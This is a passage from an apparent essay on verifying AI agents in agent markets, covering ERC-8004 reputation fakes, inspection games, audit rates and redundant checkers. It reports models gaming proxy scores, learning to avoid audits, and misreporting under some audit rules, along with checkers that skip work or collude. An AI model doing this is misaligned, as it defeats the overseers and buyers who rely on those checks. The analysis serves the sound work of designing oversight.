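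Xu and colleagues call the result a paradox because they also report that trust made the agents more successful at their tasks. The evidence for this improvement is weak. For Llama, they quote the same numbers and cite the same chart for both task success and over-exposure, so the numbers don't show a separate benefit.

Over-exposure also varied with the software that ran the conversations. With DeepSeek at the lowest trust setting, it was 12%, 26% and 38% in three different frameworks. Over-exposure was higher than average for urgent or unexpected requests, at 41%. It was only 20% for impersonation attempts, perhaps because they looked suspicious.

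Two defences helped at high trust. Splitting the sensitive information among several agents, so that no single one could reveal it all, cut Llama's rate from 71% to 38%. A guardian agent that reviewed each reply before it was sent reduced the rate to 36%. For DeepSeek, the same defences reduced the rate from 50% to 39% and 40%. At the lowest trust setting, splitting the information raised both models' rates by about 10 points. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the extra messages it required, which their strict scoring counted as slight exposure.

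The buyer should decide how often to inspect a supplier separately from how much data to give it. A supplier with a good record may deserve fewer inspections, but it still needs only the columns of the customer file that it needed in the first week. Tomašev and colleagues would let agents with high reputations work with little intervention, but they also want every permission limited to what the task requires. That limit should apply however good the agent's record becomes.

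### Borrowing other people's experience

A buyer who has never hired the remote agent has no record of its own, and so might look for other customers' ratings. ERC-8004, the blockchain system in which anyone can register an agent, was meant to supply them. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed it as an addition to A2A, which in their view assumed that the client and the remote agent already trusted each other. It has three registries:

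- The **Identity Registry** gives each agent a number and a token, linked to a file that describes the agent and lists its addresses.
- The **Reputation Registry** stores ratings. Any wallet can post a number about an agent, with up to two labels and a link to supporting evidence. The only wallets it turns away are those of the agent's owner and operators.
- The **Validation Registry** is for independent checks. An agent asks a named validator to examine a piece of work, for example by doing it again, and the validator posts the result.

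De Rossi and colleagues wanted security to rise with the value at risk, so that ratings would be enough for ordering a pizza and a medical diagnosis would need validation. But the Validation Registry, the only one of the three registries that could record a direct check, is missing. Singh (2026) reports in *What is ERC-8004?* that the developers withdrew it for rework, while the other two run on more than twenty networks.

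Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three of those networks, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from launch until 13 May 2026. They found about 173,000 registered agents, few of them with a live service, and 155,000 ratings:

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
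| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A Sybil attack uses many false identities to gain influence. To find the fakes, Xiong and colleagues traced which wallet had first sent money to each reviewer's wallet, and flagged groups of reviewers with a common source. This evidence is indirect, because unrelated customers of the same currency exchange can also share a first funder. The flagged percentages are therefore better read as strongly suspected fakes than as proven ones. The reviewers' behaviour supports the suspicion, though, because the largest groups moved through long lists of agents, posting the same scores and labels repeatedly.

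Even a small number of fakes could do a lot of damage, because the registry's summary is a plain average and almost any number is allowed. For an agent with *n* ratings averaging *m*, a single rating of

*v* = (*n* + 1)τ − *nm*

moves the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would stop this trick but not the slower version. An agent with a single honest rating of 80 reaches an average of 90 with one fake 100, and the median agent on each network needed only one such rating to get there.

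Reputation ratings don't always measure the same thing. Some reviewers rate from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100 under the same label, and several hundred entries recorded as ratings on Base are revenue figures. The scores of agents registered on more than one network showed no significant correlation between networks.

An operator can easily evade the ban on rating its own agent by opening a new wallet. An intermediate draft of the standard on Ethereum's site required the rated agent to authorise each reviewer in advance. That would have kept out strangers who wanted to ruin a score. But an operator could still have authorised its own fake customers, and the draft acknowledged that Sybil attacks remained possible.

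Little money is at stake so far. The median agent on Base with traceable payments had received $0.70. That is 259 times the cost of a fake rating, but such small sums make the registry a poor guide to a busy market. With more at stake, honest customers might leave more ratings, and cheats would have more reason to imitate them. There is also little sign yet of agents building trust in one another. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a forum analysis, reports that they rarely interact and that most ratings come from ordinary wallets.

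### Could the registry be repaired?

Xiong and colleagues propose six changes, which they have not tested:

1. Define one test for whether an agent is live, and hide agents that fail it.
2. Give every label a fixed unit and range, and average only ratings with the same label.
3. Replace the plain average with a median or trimmed mean, and limit each reviewer's influence.
4. Require each rating to refer to a real payment or task, or at least count those with evidence separately.
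5. Make influence more expensive as the stakes rise, for example with a deposit that a reviewer loses if a dispute shows the rating to be false.
6. Group reviewers who share a source of funds or a proven identity, and cap each group's influence.

The first two are simple and would make the registry easier to read, but they wouldn't stop anyone from lying. The third would do little by itself. A median resists manipulation only until about half the ratings are false, and on BSC and Base more than 90% of ratings come from flagged reviewers. Rated agents on Ethereum average only two ratings each, so one fake rating is often half the total.

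Requiring a payment would help more, because each false rating would need a transaction. But an operator can pay its own agent from a second wallet and lose only the fees. A receipt shows only that money moved, so someone still has to establish that the customer was independent. The sixth change addresses this, at least until cheats learn to fund their wallets from separate sources. Deposits would make fakes expensive, but someone would have to inspect the work to settle disputes.

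All six repairs would leave two other problems unsolved. Singh points out that an owner can sell an agent's identity together with its ratings, so a buyer who checks those ratings may see a record that somebody else earned. Old scores also remain after an agent's model changes, and a buyer's own record of the agent has the same problem. The remedy in both cases is to treat a change of owner or model as the start of a new relationship and go back to monitoring every round.

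Singh advises using only ratings that come from known clients or include proof of payment. This is sensible, but it leaves very few ratings. Based on the share of ratings with evidence of a payment or task, about 40 would remain on Ethereum, roughly 860 on Base and almost none on BSC. For now, a buyer on these networks can use the registry to find agents to try, but should inspect each agent's first jobs as closely as if it had no ratings.

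## When a check is worth its cost

Whether the buyer's agent should spend $5 inspecting the file that has just arrived depends on how likely the file is to be bad, how often a check would reveal the problem, and how much of the damage the buyer could still prevent. Inspecting a new supplier's first jobs closely is a good habit, but the agent should still consider these factors before paying for a check.

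### A rule for a single check

Suppose the buyer's agent has a "completed" message and can either accept the file or check it first, rejecting it if the check raises an alarm. Six quantities matter:

- *q*, the probability that the remote agent has not complied, given the signal it sent
- *d*, the detection rate
- *L*, the loss that the check can still avert
- *c*, the cost of the check
- *f*, the false-alarm rate
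- *A*, the cost of a false alarm, such as paying somebody to redo good work

The check averts *L* only when the agent has failed to comply and the check reveals it, so its expected benefit is *qdL*. The buyer pays *c* every time. It also pays *A* when the agent has complied and the check raises an alarm anyway, which happens with probability (1 − *q*)*f*. The check is therefore worth making when

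*qdL* > *c* + (1 − *q*)*fA*.

To estimate *q*, suppose that 5% of these jobs are bad, and that agents report success on every good job and 60% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 jobs, the buyer receives success reports for all 950 good ones and 30 of the 50 bad ones, so *q* = 30/980, or about 3.1%.

Now suppose the check costs $5, its detection rate is 80%, its false-alarm rate is 2%, and a false alarm costs $100. The right-hand side is $5 + 0.969 × 0.02 × $100 ≈ $6.94. The left-hand side is 0.031 × 0.8 × *L*, or about 0.0245*L*. The check pays for itself once *L* exceeds about $283.

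*L* can be much larger than the $40 fee. If the principal is about to post 600 letters at $1 each and a bad file would waste them all, *L* is $600 and the check is worth about $7.75 more than it costs. If the buyer can at most get its $40 back, even a free check loses money, because on average it prevents $0.98 in losses and causes $1.94 in false alarms.

That last result assumes the buyer rejects the file at the first alarm. This would be rash, since about 44% of this check's alarms would be false. The buyer can first ask the remote agent about the doubtful rows. If that reduces the cost of a false alarm to $5, the $5 check is worth its cost once *L* exceeds $208, and a free check becomes worth making on the $40 job.

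The answer depends most on *q*, which a buyer dealing with a stranger can only guess. Advani's customer-service tests implied that about 11% of the success claims in the airline runs were false. At that rate, and with the original cost of a false alarm, the check would be worth its cost from about $77 upward.

### Better signals, late checks and losses that can't be undone

A more informative signal makes the check less valuable. With everything else as before, the threshold depends on how often a bad job still produces a success report:

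| Bad jobs that still produce a success report | *q* | The check pays once *L* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% | $173 |
| 60% | 3.1% | $283 |
| 10% | 0.5% | $1,669 |

In the first row, the message carries no information, so *q* equals the share of jobs that are bad. In the last row, the buyer can reasonably skip the check on most small jobs. A signed Agent Card would lower *q* only if bad suppliers were less likely than good ones to have one.

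Delay reduces *L*. If 400 of the 600 letters have already gone out, the check can save only $200 of postage, and its expected benefit falls to $4.90, which is less than it costs. An inspection halfway through the job is too early, because it will find duplicates that the agent hasn't reached yet. The best time to check is usually after the agent has finished and before the buyer acts on the result.

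A check is more valuable when a loss can't be reversed, but it is of little use after the loss has happened. Suppose the buyer is about to overwrite its only copy of the customer database, and rebuilding it after a bad file would cost $2,000. The check then has an expected benefit of $49. If the buyer keeps a backup it can restore for $50, the benefit drops to $1.22, and the buyer can skip the check. Making a step reversible is often cheaper than checking it, though a backup helps only if somebody notices the fault while the backup still exists.

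A test of whether the remote agent deleted its copy is unlikely to detect a violation, and most of the harm has already happened by the time a planted customer receives a sales message. With a detection rate of 5% and no false alarms, a $5 test would pay only if it could avert a loss of more than about $3,270.

### Which step to check

A long job offers many moments for a check. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, compared several of them using a coding agent that ran on the model MiniMax-M2.7 and worked through 500 real software bugs. "Verifying" a step here means that the agent proposes up to five possible next actions and a model picks one. In the first set of tests, MiniMax-M2.7 made the choice itself:

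| Steps verified | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Cost relative to no verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| While exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| While writing the fix | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| While testing the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| While closing out the task | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

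Close-out verification solved the most tasks and used the fewest resources of the methods that verified anything. Verifying at fixed intervals took about five times as many checks as close-out verification and solved fewer tasks than no verification. Zou and colleagues conclude that which steps an agent verifies matters more than how many. This fits the reasoning about timing, because at close-out the evidence is complete and the agent can still change its work.

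The differences in tasks solved are small, however. Close-out and fixed intervals differ by eight tasks out of 500, each verification method had a single run, and the results without verification varied by about 1.4 points between runs. The costs also leave out the separate model that recognised which phase the agent was in. The finding about cost is firmer, since verifying every step more than doubled the cost for a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

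The researchers then trained a small model to score each proposed action and ask for alternatives only when the score was low. It intervened at 3.4% of steps and raised the share of tasks solved from 75.5% to 77.2%, at 1.09 times the cost, not counting the cost of running the small model. With a second coding model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share rose from 72.6% to 74.3%. On 202 tasks with less predictable outcomes, the share solved was highest, at 72.3%, when another version of the small model intervened at about 0.5% of steps, and fell to 67.2% when it intervened at every step.

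The decision rule lets us calculate the cost of each extra task solved. If a plain attempt costs $1, the trained model adds 9 cents per attempt and solves 1.7 more tasks per hundred, or about $5 per extra task. Assuming the measured gains are accurate, close-out verification costs about $26 per extra task, and verifying every step costs more than $260.

The agent did worse when it was told about the verification. When Zou and colleagues gave it a verifier as a tool and asked it to propose varied alternatives, it solved only 69% to 70% of tasks, apparently because producing alternatives disrupted its exploration of the code. All of these checks help a cooperative agent choose its next move, so they provide little evidence about how to catch a counterparty that wants to hide something.

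### When the counterparty responds

The decision rule holds *q* fixed. But if a remote agent's operator learns that the buyer never checks files worth less than $283, the operator can do those files badly, and *q* will rise. Economists study this with the inspection game, in which one side chooses whether to cheat and the other whether to check.

Suppose that skimping on a file saves the operator *g* = $10, and that an operator who is caught keeps the $10 but pays a penalty *P* = $50. A check costs the buyer *k* = $5 and always detects cheating, and the buyer then recovers *r* = $100, which is everything the bad file would have cost it. In each cell below, the operator's payoff comes first:

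| | Buyer checks | Buyer doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Operator cheats | −$40, +$95 | +$10, $0 |
| Operator complies | $0, −$5 | $0, $0 |

The buyer's payoffs include only what a check costs and recovers. Leaving out the initial $100 loss from cheating simplifies the table without affecting the buyer's choice.

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the buyer always checks, the operator complies. The checks then find nothing, so the buyer stops checking. The operator then starts to cheat, which gives the buyer a reason to check again. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

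Let *y* be the probability of a check and *x* the probability of cheating. Cheating earns the operator *g* − *yP* on average and complying earns nothing, so the operator is indifferent when

*y* = *g*/*P* = 10/50 = 20%.

Checking earns the buyer *xr* − *k* on average, so the buyer is indifferent when

*x* = *k*/*r* = 5/100 = 5%.

The second condition is the decision rule for a check that catches all cheating and raises no false alarms. Cheating settles at exactly the level where a check stops being worthwhile.

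Doubling the penalty to $100 lowers the checking rate to 10% but leaves cheating at 5%, because *P* does not appear in the formula for *x*. If cheating became rarer, the buyer would stop checking, and cheating would rise again. The buyer saves $0.50 per job by checking half as often, but loses the same amount to the extra cheating it fails to catch. But halving the cost of a check, *k*, would halve the rate of cheating.

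Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, trace this result to George Tsebelis, who used it to illustrate the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" of treating a contest with an opponent as a decision made alone. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls it the strategic incentive effect, in which each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour.

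### What people did in the laboratory

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the prediction with 196 people in Leipzig. Participants earned money in a quiz and then played 30 rounds in groups of four. Two of them could steal from each other, and each of these two had an inspector who could pay to see what they had done. A theft gained the thief 5 points, and the penalty was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. Inspecting cost 5 points and catching a thief earned 10, so theory predicted theft in 50% of cases at either penalty. The ranges below cover the middle half of the rounds:

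| Order and penalty | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty first: low | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| Low penalty first: high | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| High penalty first: low | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| High penalty first: high | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |

Inspectors checked less often when the penalty rose, but the drop was much smaller than the theory predicts. Theft also fell, contrary to the theory. Rauhut and Junker reproduced the pattern with simulated players whose decisions were about half calculation and half chance. They conclude that punishment deters people because people don't reason as the theory assumes.

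The implications for AI agents are unclear. An operator's software could record thousands of jobs and estimate how often a buyer checks far better than a student can in 30 rounds. If so, harsher penalties might deter the software less than they deter people.

Ishikawa and Fontanari offer a different way out of the paradox. In their simulations, players copy whoever has just earned more. Cheating and checking cycle endlessly around the equilibrium in very large populations, but in small ones chance eventually pushes cheating to zero or 100%. Cheating was more likely to die out when penalties were either high or barely above the gain from cheating, and least likely when they were in between. But the players only copy what others nearby are already doing, so a form of cheating that dies out can't return. In an open market, new suppliers enter all the time, and some will bring it back.

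### Announcing an audit rate and keeping to it

The paradox depends on the buyer deciding each time whether a check is worthwhile. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes an alternative called leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy in advance and commits to it.

Suppose the buyer commits to checking 21% of jobs, just above the equilibrium rate. Cheating now earns the operator $10 − 0.21 × $50, or −$0.50, so a rational operator complies every time. The buyer spends $1.05 per job on checks and loses nothing to cheating. In the equilibrium without commitment, cheating and checks together cost it $5 per job. Doubling the penalty would let the buyer deter cheating by checking just over 10% of jobs, for about half the money.

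Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, extend this to many agents who make claims about themselves, and assume that the agents settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the auditor. In their worked example, half the agents deserve a payment of 1 and half deserve 2. An audit costs 1, and an agent caught falsely claiming 2 is fined 4. Lying therefore gains an agent 1 and has an expected penalty of four times the audit rate, so the threshold is an audit rate of 1/4. Every agent who deserves 1 lies when the rate is below that threshold, and all agents tell the truth when it is above. The auditor's payoff rises from about 0.25 just below the threshold to almost 1.9 just above it.

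Das and colleagues also prove that a higher penalty or a cheaper audit never hurts an auditor who commits. If the penalty rises, the auditor can audit proportionally less often and get the same behaviour at a lower cost. In their model, an auditor who adjusts the audit rate to the overall pattern of claims does no better than one who fixes it beforehand, as long as penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments.

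The jump at the tipping point makes it dangerous to set the rate too precisely, because the buyer has to guess what cheating is worth to the operator. If skimping saves $15 instead of $10, a 21% rate deters nobody and the operator cheats on every job. An imperfect check also needs a higher rate. With a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, what deters the operator is the difference between the two:

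*y* > *g* / ((*d* − *f*)*P*) = 10 / (0.78 × 50) ≈ 26%.

A buyer that checks less often after a run of good work, as in the threshold strategy, should still keep its checking rate above this floor unless losing the buyer's future business would itself be a large penalty for the seller.

The operator also has to know the rate. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) ran an experiment with 675 people in groups of three. One member of each group could take about €9 meant for a charity, and saw the fine for doing so but not the probability of detection. When a participant had set the fine, those in charge of detection chose a higher probability for higher fines, the opposite of what the inspection game predicts. The potential takers didn't anticipate this. Their average estimate of the detection probability changed by no more than about five percentage points between the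 lowest and highest fines, rising in two versions of the experiment and falling in the third.

Friehe and colleagues infer that raising a penalty does little to raise the perceived risk of detection if monitoring stays hidden. The larger fines still reduced taking. The experiment is a loose test of the inspection game, because enforcers earned no money for catching someone and only four of the 151 groups that could choose a fine chose the highest one. For a buyer, the lesson is to publish the audit rate along with the penalty.

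Once every operator complies, each check costs $5 and finds nothing, so the buyer has an incentive to skip the checks it promised. It can take the decision out of its own hands by having separate software pick which jobs to check at random after delivery, and by publishing how many it has checked.

Honest mistakes also make the promise easier to keep. Suppose a check costs $5 and recovers $100 when it finds a spoiled file. If agents accidentally spoil more than 5% of files, the buyer should check every file even when nobody cheats, because the checks recover more than they cost. If accidents are rarer, the buyer needs only enough checks to deter cheating, and has to accept that most accidental errors will get through.

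### Many small fines or a few large ones

If only the expected fine matters, the buyer could check 2% of jobs with a $500 fine instead of 20% with a $50 fine. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested this idea on small language models in training. Such training often rewards a model with scores from a second model that stands in for human judgement, and the first model learns to produce answers that score higher than they should. In an audit, the researchers replaced the score with one from more reliable scoring models and subtracted a fine if the original had been far too high.

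In one experiment, the expected fine stayed constant while the audit probability varied. Raising that probability from 2% to 20% made independent judging models prefer the trained model's answers about 4 percentage points more often. Rare audits with large fines were barely better than no audits.

This supports frequent checks, but deterrence may not fully explain the result. Each audit also gave the model a more accurate score to learn from, so ten times as many audits meant ten times as much of this better feedback. A deployed agent doesn't normally learn from a fine, but its operator does and may react differently. In any case, large penalties are impractical for a $40 job.

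Wang and colleagues also compared random audits with audits targeted at suspicious answers, which one scoring model rated much higher than another did. The two methods worked equally well per audit. With targeted audits, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the audit threshold, which the researchers read as an early sign that the models were learning to avoid audits. Similarly, a buyer who inspects every job above $500 will probably see some sellers price poor work just below that amount.

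### When the report decides what gets checked

Saving effort by inspecting the parts of a job that the remote agent itself flags as doubtful can backfire. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. They asked language models to report, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each part of an input had influenced an answer. A verifier could test a report by changing that part several times and measuring the share of changes that altered the answer. The model lost points equal to the squared difference between its report and that share.

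An honest model loses points under this rule because the measurements are noisy. If a part changes the answer half the time and the verifier tests it three times, the measured share can't be exactly one half, so an honest report of 0.5 loses 0.083 points on average. An unchecked report loses nothing, so if the verifier uses its limited checks on the parts the model reports as important, the model scores best by reporting that nothing mattered.

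Rewarding the model for each important part that the verifier checks creates the opposite problem, because the model then gains by exaggerating the influence of parts that had none. Zhang and colleagues instead reserve a share of the checks for parts chosen without regard to the report. With five parts, two checks and a fifth of the checking reserved, every part has at least an 8% chance of being checked. They prove that even a small reserve can make honesty better for the model than total silence, which is a weaker guarantee than making honesty the best possible report.

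Five commercial models from different tests behaved as the theory predicts when the researchers explained the payoffs, switching almost completely between silence and honesty as the audit rule changed. This shows that the models can follow such incentives when they are explained, but not that they look for them unprompted. The buyer should still check some rows the remote agent is confident about, because otherwise an agent that admits to 12 uncertain addresses gets more scrutiny than one that admits to none.

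### Paying the checker

The buyer may hire another agent to do the checking, and that agent needs a reason to look. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a solver that may misbehave and an auditor that earns a reward for each catch, pays for each audit and loses something when it accuses an honest solver. In equilibrium, the solver behaves well with probability

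(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false accusation).

With a $100 reward, a $5 audit and no false accusations, the rate of good behaviour is 95%, the same as in the simpler game. If false alarms cost the auditor an average of $2 per audit of honest work, the rate falls to 93%, because cheating must be more common for auditing to be worthwhile. Harsher penalties for the solver again reduce how often the auditor checks, but not how often the solver cheats.

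Agarwal and colleagues respond by changing the rewards as the two agents learn. One small model learned to write code or decline, and another learned to write a test that would expose a bug. After each of 80 rounds, a controller chose among eight sets of rewards based on the results so far. Counting both attempts and refusals, the share of wrong solutions fell from 62% to 29%, while two versions with fixed rewards ended at about 60%. On a separate set of programming problems, the adaptive version gave wrong solutions 57% of the time, compared with 84% for one of the fixed versions, but it also declined more often and solved fewer problems. Each version had only one training run.

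A simpler remedy is for the buyer to plant errors in some of the files it sends to an auditing agent. If the auditor earns $100 for each error it catches and spends $5 on each audit, planting an error in one file in 20 would cover its costs even if every supplier were honest. The planted errors would also show how often the auditor catches an error when there is one.

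## What a second or third checker adds

A buyer who doubts that one auditor catches enough faults could hire a second or third. Their work would be a redundant check, meaning one that covers something another party has already checked or is expected to check. Its value depends on whether the auditors miss the same faults and whether each of them actually does the checking.

Suppose each of three checkers misses 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same fault 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. If instead half of each checker's misses are faults that none of them can detect, such as a well-formed address on a street that doesn't exist, those faults make up 10% of the total and get through however many checkers the buyer hires. Each checker independently misses one in nine of the rest, so three together miss 10% + 90% × (1/9)³, or about 10.1%.

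| Checkers | Faults missed, independent misses | Faults missed, half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |

Adding checkers also increases false alarms. If each checker wrongly flags 2% of good files, independently of the others, and the buyer rejects a file at any alarm, three checkers reject 5.9% of good files. These rejections could matter more than the missed faults. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of 12 language-model reviewers on hardware designs, the main failure was rejecting correct work. The buyer could wait for two alarms out of three, which would nearly eliminate independent false alarms, but the three checkers would then miss 10.4% of faults even if their misses were independent.

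### How far language models share errors

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer most of 100 people had chosen counted as right. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. All nine were wrong on the same 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would have been expected if their errors had been independent.

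The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

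Some of this overlap may come from the questions. Many of the pairs had divided the human annotators, so models that shared a reasonable minority reading all counted as wrong. Mathematics leaves less room for interpretation, but Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 problems. That is 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from how often pairs of models fail together. Testing checkers two at a time can therefore understate how much a whole panel misses. Errors in the answer key could explain some of the 17, since they would make every model look wrong.

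An obvious precaution is to take the second checker from a different developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows how much this can help. If two checkers miss shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of faults, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, both miss a fault with probability

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ*√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

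If checkers share half their misses, as in the example, *ρ* is about 0.44. Gorbett and colleagues measured *ρ* for 15 open models judging true and false statements, using simple classifiers that extracted a verdict from each model's internal activity. It averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of classifier, it was higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

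Under the formula, a checker's accuracy appears to matter more than its family. Two checkers that each miss 20% of faults jointly miss 9.8% at a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2% at 0.26. Replacing one of them with a checker that misses only 10% lowers the joint miss rate to 6.3%, even at the higher correlation.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had the same difficulty separating diversity from skill. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation that one model had written. One fresh review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, which may have been the better reviewer.

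### The verifier's dilemma

A checker can also miss a fault by not looking. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (Jain, Saxena and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem in Ethereum, where computers called miners were supposed to check every transaction. At the time, miners earned money for winning a race to solve puzzles and nothing for checking, so a miner who skipped a slow check got ahead in the race.

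The general problem is called the verifier's dilemma. If checks deter all cheating, there is nothing to find, and a hired checker's best choice is to report "success" without looking. Once every checker does this, cheating becomes worthwhile again. The inspection game is circular in the same way, but there the buyer bears the loss from a missed fault, while a hired checker may not.

Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, turn the dilemma into a theorem with three premises:

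- a checker can report only "success" or "fail";
- honest work always passes an honest check;
- an honest check costs something.

Under these premises, no scheme of rewards and penalties has an equilibrium in which the worker and the checkers are all certain to be honest. This is because a real check of honest work always ends in "success", so a checker can report "success" without looking and receive the same payment for less work.

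The theorem still allows an equilibrium with a little cheating and some checking, like the one in the inspection game. The theorem also matters less when honest workers make mistakes, as AI agents do, because a checker paid for each discovery then has mistakes to find.

The planted errors suggested earlier would help even with flawless workers, but they are hard to make when the job is to train a model and the checker repeats parts of the training. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*. A convincing fake takes a lot of real computation. A crude fake is wrong almost everywhere, so the checker can spot it after repeating one part and skip the rest. Someone also has to settle the dispute if the checker reports an error that the worker denies.

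One solution is to replace errors with harmless marks. The worker trains some randomly chosen parts with a different random seed, which doesn't spoil the result, and the checker has to say which of two kinds of mark each part carries. A checker that guesses is wrong half the time and loses more for a wrong answer than it earns for a right one.

Planted errors can also make an auditor look better than it is. In *RTLReviewBench*, reviewers missed real bugs more often than artificial ones. A buyer of file-cleaning services could reduce this problem by planting copies of mistakes that suppliers made in earlier jobs.

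Another remedy is to compare checkers' reports, which the buyer can do without knowing the truth. Suppose 20% of files contain a fault, an audit costs the auditor $5 and always finds the fault, and the buyer pays each of two auditors as follows:

| | The other auditor reports a fault | The other auditor reports a clean file |
|---|---|---|
| This auditor reports a fault | +$30 | −$30 |
| This auditor reports a clean file | −$30 | +$5 |

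If the other auditor is honest, an honest auditor earns 0.2 × $30 + 0.8 × $5 − $5 = $5 per file, while an auditor who reports every file as clean without opening it loses $2 per file on average. But if fewer than about 8% of files are faulty, the lazy auditor earns more than the honest one, and the dilemma returns. "It Takes Two" therefore combines the comparison with planted marks, which keep discoveries frequent, and proves that suitable payments exist under fairly mild conditions.

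Collusion remains a weakness, because two auditors who agree to report a fault every time would each collect $30 per file without opening any. The payment scheme in "It Takes Two" can withstand a small share of dishonest checkers, but colluders who pool what they have seen may still profit. The scheme also depends on honest checkers making independent observations, and the studies of shared errors give good reason to doubt that they do. If two honest auditors miss the same fault, they both report that a bad file is clean, and the buyer pays them both.

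Jain and colleagues propose deposits instead. Anyone may challenge a result, and whoever turns out to be wrong forfeits a deposit. This works only if at least one participant is able and willing to check.

### Waiting for somebody else

When one check would protect everybody, each participant may leave it to someone else. Economists and sociologists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose *n* agents are about to use the same customer file. An agent that checks the file loses *c*, and every agent gains *b* if at least one checks.

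Let *a* be the probability that any one agent checks. An agent that checks gets *b* − *c* for certain. An agent that waits gets *b* only if one of the other *n* − 1 agents checks. In equilibrium the two choices are equally good:

*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − (1 − *a*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>)

(1 − *a*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> = *c*/*b*

The chance that nobody checks is (1 − *a*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which equals (*c*/*b*)<sup>*n*/(*n*−1)</sup>. Weesie and Franzen (1998), in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, take this result from earlier work by Andreas Diekmann. With *c*/*b* = 0.2, it gives:

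| Potential checkers | Chance that each one checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

A single agent would always check, because it has nobody else to rely on. The expected number of checks is about 1.6 in every row, so ten agents make about as many checks as two, but spread them less usefully. About half the time, two or more of the ten check the same file.

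Weesie and Franzen show that sharing the cost of checking among those who volunteer makes each agent more willing to check. By their formula, the chance that nobody checks in a very large group with the same costs and benefits is about 7%, compared with 20% when every volunteer bears the full cost.

In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer, contrary to the theory. Random variation in people's decisions can explain the second result, because a large group is more likely to include somebody who volunteers anyway. Copies of one language model may vary less than people do, so it would be risky to rely on the same effect.

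### One agent against a team of nine

AI agents can leave a check undone even when they share a goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single coding agent and to a team of a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager split each job into eight modules and assigned one to each coder. The coders shared a folder but couldn't message one another.

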